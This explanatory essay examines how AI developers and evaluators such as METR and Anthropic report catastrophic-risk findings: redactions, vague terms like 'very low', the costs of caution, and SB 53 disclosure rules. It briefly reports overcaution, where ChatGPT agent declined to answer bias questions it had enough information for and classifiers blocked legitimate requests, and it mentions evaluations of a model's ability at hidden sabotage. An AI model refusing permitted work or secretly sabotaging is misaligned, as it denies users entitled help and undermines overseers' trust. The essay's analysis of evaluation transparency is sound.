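Reviewers with access can also correct a summary before publication. The first version of METR's 2025 review listed 6 significant issues and 17 minor ones. After revisions and further explanation from Anthropic, the final version listed 3 significant issues and 9 minor ones. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic told METR privately that a set of sabotage experiments had methodological problems, and that the model was probably worse at hidden sabotage than reported. Readers of the public report did not have this information,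 which made METR slightly less worried about the model's ability to carry out hidden sabotage and slightly more worried that other experiments in the report had undetected errors.

Redaction statements can be incomplete. In the four-company project, any participant could have withdrawn silently before approving the release of its information. METR decided which redactions were important enough to mention, and acknowledged that companies had removed some interesting supporting details without a note. It also wrote that it depends on good relationships with the companies and sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant.

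In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra of METR, writing in a personal capacity, argues that evaluators should publish far more evidence. She says AI companies' safety claims are too imprecise for anyone to verify or disprove. If evaluators publish only a judgement, outsiders can't tell a rigorous evaluator from a friendly one. Her argument applies to METR's own November assessment, although Anthropic, not METR, redacted the evidence.

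### How people read "very low"

In its February report, Anthropic rated the overall risk in four areas without giving numbers. It rated automated research "very low", sabotage and known chemical or biological weapons "very low but not negligible", and novel weapons "low risk, but with substantial uncertainty". Just below the table of ratings, it summarized all four risks as low. That wording is more cautious than three of the ratings, but it omits the "substantial uncertainty" from the fourth.

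Research in other fields suggests that people read such words very differently from how writers intend them. *Comparison of two methods of presenting risk information to patients about the side effects of medicines* (Knapp, Raynor and Berry, 2004) studied 120 heart patients taking statins. Patients who read that pancreatitis was a "rare" side effect put the chance at 18% on average. Those who read the actual figure, 0.04%, still put it too high, at 2.1%, but were much closer.

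Budescu, Por and colleagues (2014), in *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world*, found a similar pattern in 24 countries. People took the climate panel's probability terms to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the panel intended. Adding a numerical range next to each term brought their interpretations closer to the official meaning and helped them tell the terms apart.

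If this carries over to AI, many people will think a "very low" risk is higher than the developer meant. That error is on the cautious side, but it would blur the difference between "very low" and "low", which was the main news in Anthropic's August report. Specialists could easily make the opposite mistake, though none of the research described here tested either group on AI risk reports. Developers have no accident statistics from which to calculate a number like 0.04%, but they could publish the range they have in mind and label it as judgement. Without a range, "very low" could mean one in a hundred to one reader and one in a million to another, and few people would accept the same precautions for both.

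### What caution costs

Repeated warnings can lose their effect. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) found that tornadoes killed more people in parts of the United States where a larger share of warnings had been false alarms. A one-standard-deviation increase in the false-alarm rate was associated with 12% to 29% more deaths. Michigan's hospital likewise paused its sepsis alerts when nurses complained that there were too many.

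Tornado warnings are an imperfect comparison for AI, because people can see that a tornado didn't come but rarely learn whether a precautionary label was needed. The more likely problem with AI is that every new model gets the label and people stop learning anything from it. A developer can reduce this problem by distinguishing "established" from "not ruled out", and by withdrawing a precaution when better tests allow it.

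Unnecessary safeguards also block useful work. Anthropic expected its ASL-3 classifiers to stop some legitimate requests and to add moderately to computing costs. The ChatGPT agent card has an example of excessive caution on a test of social bias. The agent did worse than o3 on questions with a clear answer, largely because it declined to answer when it had enough information.

If there is a 5% chance that a model has crossed a threshold, a safeguard is worthwhile only when the harm it would prevent is more than 20 times as great as its downsides. Most safeguards against mass-casualty weapons easily meet that standard, at least if they work and are narrow. Anthropic tried to keep its classifiers narrow by aiming them at extended help with building weapons, not at single facts that anyone can look up. A vague precaution that slows all scientific work would be much harder to justify.

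Added length is also a drawback, because few people who skip a 300-page system card will read a 74-word verdict with two conditions as carefully as a 6-word one. But the most useful addition, "probably below the threshold, but we can't rule it out," is only ten words long and prevents the most dangerous misreading. The configuration and dates can go in the next sentence, as long as people who quote the first one can find them.

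Fuller evidence can help attackers or competitors. OpenAI withheld the details of successful attacks on ChatGPT agent to avoid giving future attackers a roadmap. METR agreed with Anthropic's redactions in 2025, judging that publishing the material would have done little or nothing for safety or transparency. Cotra disagrees with part of this objection. She thinks companies should publish more detail about their safety methods, because public documents are the main way they learn about one another's methods.

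The objection is strongest for training methods and attack techniques, and much weaker for ranges, test dates and expiry conditions. If a developer disclosed that it thinks its model may have crossed a threshold, a rival would learn very little about how to build the model.

### What the law requires

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments and the results when they release a new frontier model, and to state how far outside evaluators were involved. The Act prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those that were reasonable and made in good faith. It doesn't require the summaries to include a range, a test configuration or an expiry date, so "the model is below the threshold" could probably comply if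 the company honestly believed it.

The Act also defines "catastrophic" more broadly than some of the documents people read. It counts an incident as catastrophic if a frontier model contributes in certain ways to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. In its February report, Anthropic used "catastrophic risk" for the most extreme harms, such as existential threats, and explained in a footnote that it handles legal definitions in separate documents. A catastrophic risk that is "very low" by Anthropic's definition could therefore be higher by the Act's definition.

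Companies can sign a code of practice to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories agree to publish summaries of their safety frameworks and model reports where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they may leave out sensitive material.

SB 53 also allows redactions, for reasons such as trade secrets and public safety. Developers must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as those reasons permit, and keep the unredacted version for five years. They don't have to disclose whether the removed material would have changed a reader's mind, so for now the public can find out only if an outside reviewer has read the unredacted version and is free to comment on it.
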